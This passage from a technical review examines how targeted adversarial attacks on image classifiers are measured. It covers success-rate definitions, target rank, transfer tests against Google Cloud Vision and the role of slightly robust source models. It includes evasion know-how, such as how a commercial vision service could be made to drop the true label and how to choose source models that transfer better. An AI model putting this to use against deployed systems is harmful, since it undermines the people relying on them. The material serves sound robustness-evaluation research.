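Whether a target is near or distant also matters for safety, because the second-ranked class is often similar to the true one, and confusing similar classes is usually much less serious than confusing unrelated ones. Separate success rates for near and distant targets are more informative than an average, which can't show which of these errors an attacker can cause. However, rank is only a rough guide to similarity, because a model's second choice can be an unrelated object.

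### Errors the model already makes

Wang and colleagues give one formula for the success rate, which measures the share of attacked images that the model labels as any class other than the true one. This is an untargeted rate, and it includes images that the model got wrong before the attack.

Ordinary classification errors probably explain some of their untargeted results. Four simple attacks had success rates ranging from 36.5% to 66.5% on VGG-16, but all scored between 39.7% and 40.8% on an adversarially trained network. Because the rate on that network hardly depended on the attack, most of it probably comes from inputs the network misclassifies even without an attack.

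This problem affects targeted rates less when the targets are random. If a model gets 20% of images wrong and its errors are spread evenly over 999 wrong classes, it already gives the target label to only about 0.02% of images. The share could be much larger for second-ranked targets, because those are the mistakes another network is likely to make without an attack. Springer and colleagues deal with this by keeping all images and plotting how often the model gives the target label to the unaltered ones.

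In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, targeted attacks on the same adversarially trained network succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, apart from one entry that looks like a mistake. So attacks succeed against it about 40% of the time or almost never, depending on the measure, and neither figure is a good estimate of its robustness.

### How close a failed attack came

An ordinary success rate treats a target in second place the same as one in last place. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* therefore records the interest class rank. In a targeted attack, this is the target's position when the attacked model sorts its logits from highest to lowest. An attack succeeds at rank $k$ if

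$$\text{rank}(t) \leq k.$$

(The paper's wording is "smaller than" $k$, but under that rule no attack could succeed at $k = 1$.) For an untargeted attack, the interest class is the true class, and the attack succeeds at $k$ if that class falls below the top $k$. A larger $k$ therefore makes a targeted attack easier and an untargeted one harder.

Suppose an attack leaves the target class at ranks 1, 1, 3, 40 and 600 on five images. It succeeds on 40% of them at $k = 1$, 60% at $k = 5$ and 80% at $k = 50$. The average rank is 129, although four of the five ranks are 40 or lower. The paper recommends the rank because it determines success at every $k$, but that holds only for a single image, and the success rates can't be recovered from the average rank.

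The paper's transfer results from ResNet-50 show what the rank adds. The stronger attack in the table uses momentum, random resizing and smoothing. Relative cross-entropy is the target's cross-entropy minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. It simplifies to the average logit minus the target logit, which is also the high-temperature limit described earlier.

| Attack | Second network | Success at rank 1 | Average rank |
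|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, cross-entropy | MobileNet-v2 | 0.0% | 345 |
| Plain, cross-entropy | Inception-v3 | 0.0% | 607 |
| Stronger, cross-entropy | Inception-v3 | 3.4% | 246 |
| Stronger, relative cross-entropy | Inception-v3 | 9.3% | 157 |
| Stronger, relative cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 | 70.2% | 4.5 |

A randomly chosen class ranks about 500th on average. The plain attack never succeeded on MobileNet-v2 or Inception-v3, but it seems to have moved the target class up the ranking on MobileNet-v2 and not on Inception-v3. On DenseNet-121, the strongest attack's failures were mostly near misses, with the target ranked about 13th on average.

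If a system acts only on the top label, an attacker gains nothing by moving the target class up to second place. But a second-place result suggests that a slightly larger budget or a better source model might be enough to make the target the top label.

### The Google Cloud Vision test

Zhao and colleagues also tried their attack on Google Cloud Vision. They generated targeted images using four networks at once (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3), then submitted 100 images whose originals the service had labelled correctly. Weng and colleagues later repeated the test with 100 randomly selected images.

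The service returns at most ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. These scores are not probabilities and don't have to sum to one. Zhao and colleagues counted a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the true class was missing from it. Because the service's labels don't match ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they treated labels with similar meanings as the same class.

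| Test | Loss | Target listed | True class missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Original | Poincaré and triplet | 8% | 44% |
| Original | Raw logit | 18% | 51% |
| Repeat | Raw logit | 16% | 51% |
| Repeat | Temperature 5 | 15% | 53% |
| Repeat | Gap between the two largest logits | 12% | 42% |

This scoring favours targeted attacks over untargeted ones. A targeted attack can count as successful even if the service lists the true class first and the target tenth, whereas an untargeted attack fails if the true class remains anywhere in the list. If only the top label had counted, the gap between 18% and 51% would probably have been wider.

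On 100 images, the raw logit loss beats cross-entropy by 11 points, which is a little more than two standard errors. The lead is probably real, and the repeat supports the raw logit figure, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

The low targeted rates don't show that the service was safe. With the raw logit loss, at least 33 lists lost the true class without gaining the target, as did at least 44 with cross-entropy. Someone who only wanted to hide an object from the service would have succeeded about half the time with either loss. An attack designed to remove the true label might have done better, since all of these images came from targeted attacks.

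An attacker may also need only one success. If each image had an independent 18% chance, ten different images would give an 86% chance of at least one hit. The test excluded queries as well, and the earlier query attack on the same service shows that an attacker can use its answers to keep improving an image. (Both transfer tests are several years old, so the rates may not apply to the current service.)

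### Features that models share

A transfer rate depends on both the source model and the model under test, so interpreting it requires knowing what the two have in common. Zhao and colleagues concluded, from images made with no limit on the perturbation, that targeted attacks transfer through features that people also recognise. They call these features robust, and say that non-robust features are enough for untargeted transfer.

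This distinction comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

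$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

For example, the shape of an animal's ears might have an average agreement of 0.5, which an attacker can lower by only 0.2, so this feature is robust. A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.4, which an attacker can lower by 0.9. It is useful but non-robust, because a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong class.

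Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, every image in the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

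The experiment is a serious objection to Zhao and colleagues' claim. The targeted perturbations contained information about the target class that another network could use, even though people couldn't see that class in them. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer in the same way, arguing that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features.

It doesn't settle the matter, though, because the new network could learn these patterns during training, whereas a transfer attack has to work on a network that has finished training and may never have learned them. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some other adversarial examples don't use such features, and that a network can't learn to classify real images from them.

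The pictures made without a limit are also weak evidence. An unlimited attack may produce an object that an attack with a budget of 16 can't. Zhao and colleagues say that small perturbations wouldn't change what people see, and they report no test of whether people could name the target class from the pictures.

### Slightly robust source models

Springer and colleagues approached the question by changing the source model. They used ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, each trained to resist L2 changes up to a certain size, and attacked 1,000 images with the raw logit loss. The rates on five other networks, including the vision transformer ViT and the image-and-text model CLIP, were:

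| Source model | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Trained to resist changes up to 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Trained to resist changes up to 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The low success rates against ViT and CLIP in the first row were largely due to the choice of source model. The other rows use the same ViT and CLIP, the same loss and the same budget, so the first row alone doesn't show that these two models resist targeted attacks.

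The same holds for some defended networks. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 did not transfer to adversarially trained networks, but the success rate rose substantially as the source network became more robust. This gives another reason to doubt the near-zero transfer rates in the previous section. The source can also change which loss looks better. With the most robust source in the table, cross-entropy beat the raw logit loss on seven of the ten networks tested.

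Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so the fact that a little of it helps targeted transfer fits the idea that such transfer uses robust features. This can't be the whole explanation, because on DenseNet-121 the more robust source did worse than the ordinary one. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged. If so, the best source model uses some features of both kinds.

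To test this more directly, Springer and colleagues altered images so that the source network's last layer of features matched those of an unrelated target picture. They then compared the features of the altered and target images on other networks, using 9,900 pairs. On VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 when the source was an ordinary network, 0.53 when it was trained to resist changes up to 0.1, and 0.33 when it was trained to resist changes up to 5. Similarity rose and fell in a similar way on the other networks. They conclude that ordinary networks share few features with each other, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them.

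These similarities are hard to compare between networks. With an ordinary source, the similarity was 0.53 for CLIP and 0.33 for VGG-16, yet targeted attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time on CLIP and 40% on VGG-16. The rise and fall on each network is better evidence, but another possible explanation is that adversarial training gives the source smoother gradients. These would help an attack find changes that work on other networks, whether or not the networks share more features. Smoother gradients wouldn't by themselves explain why too much robustness makes the attacks less successful.

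Robust and non-robust features may also be less distinct than this debate suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a perturbation that looks meaningless could still act on a pattern people would recognise in a clearer form.

Overall, the evidence supports the view that targeted transfer depends on shared features, but it is much weaker for the claim that people must be able to recognise those features.

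### Comparing published rates

Current practice has settled on a few common settings, which Wang and colleagues follow in their 2026 benchmark. They test four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. They also recommend that researchers:

- use the updated published weights for the ResNet family
- save attacked images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them, because some studies test unrounded values that an image file can't store
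- report how much computation an attack needs, since many newer attacks compute several gradients per step
- compare an attack mainly with others of the same type, and test separately how well different types combine

These rules make the comparison of attacks fairer, but they leave out much of what a reader needs to judge a model. Assigning one target per image doesn't separate near targets from distant ones, so it would help to report rates for several target ranks. Using a single source model can make a vulnerable network look safe, and a slightly robust source model would help with this. It would also help to report the untargeted rate for the same attacked images and the model's error rate without an attack, and to leave the source model out of averages.

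Even when all the settings match, a difference of about one percentage point on 1,000 images may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found almost no targeted success against most of their defences, which they take as a sign that current targeted attacks are inefficient. This is more careful than concluding that the defences are secure, because a better attack can raise a transfer rate without any change to the model.
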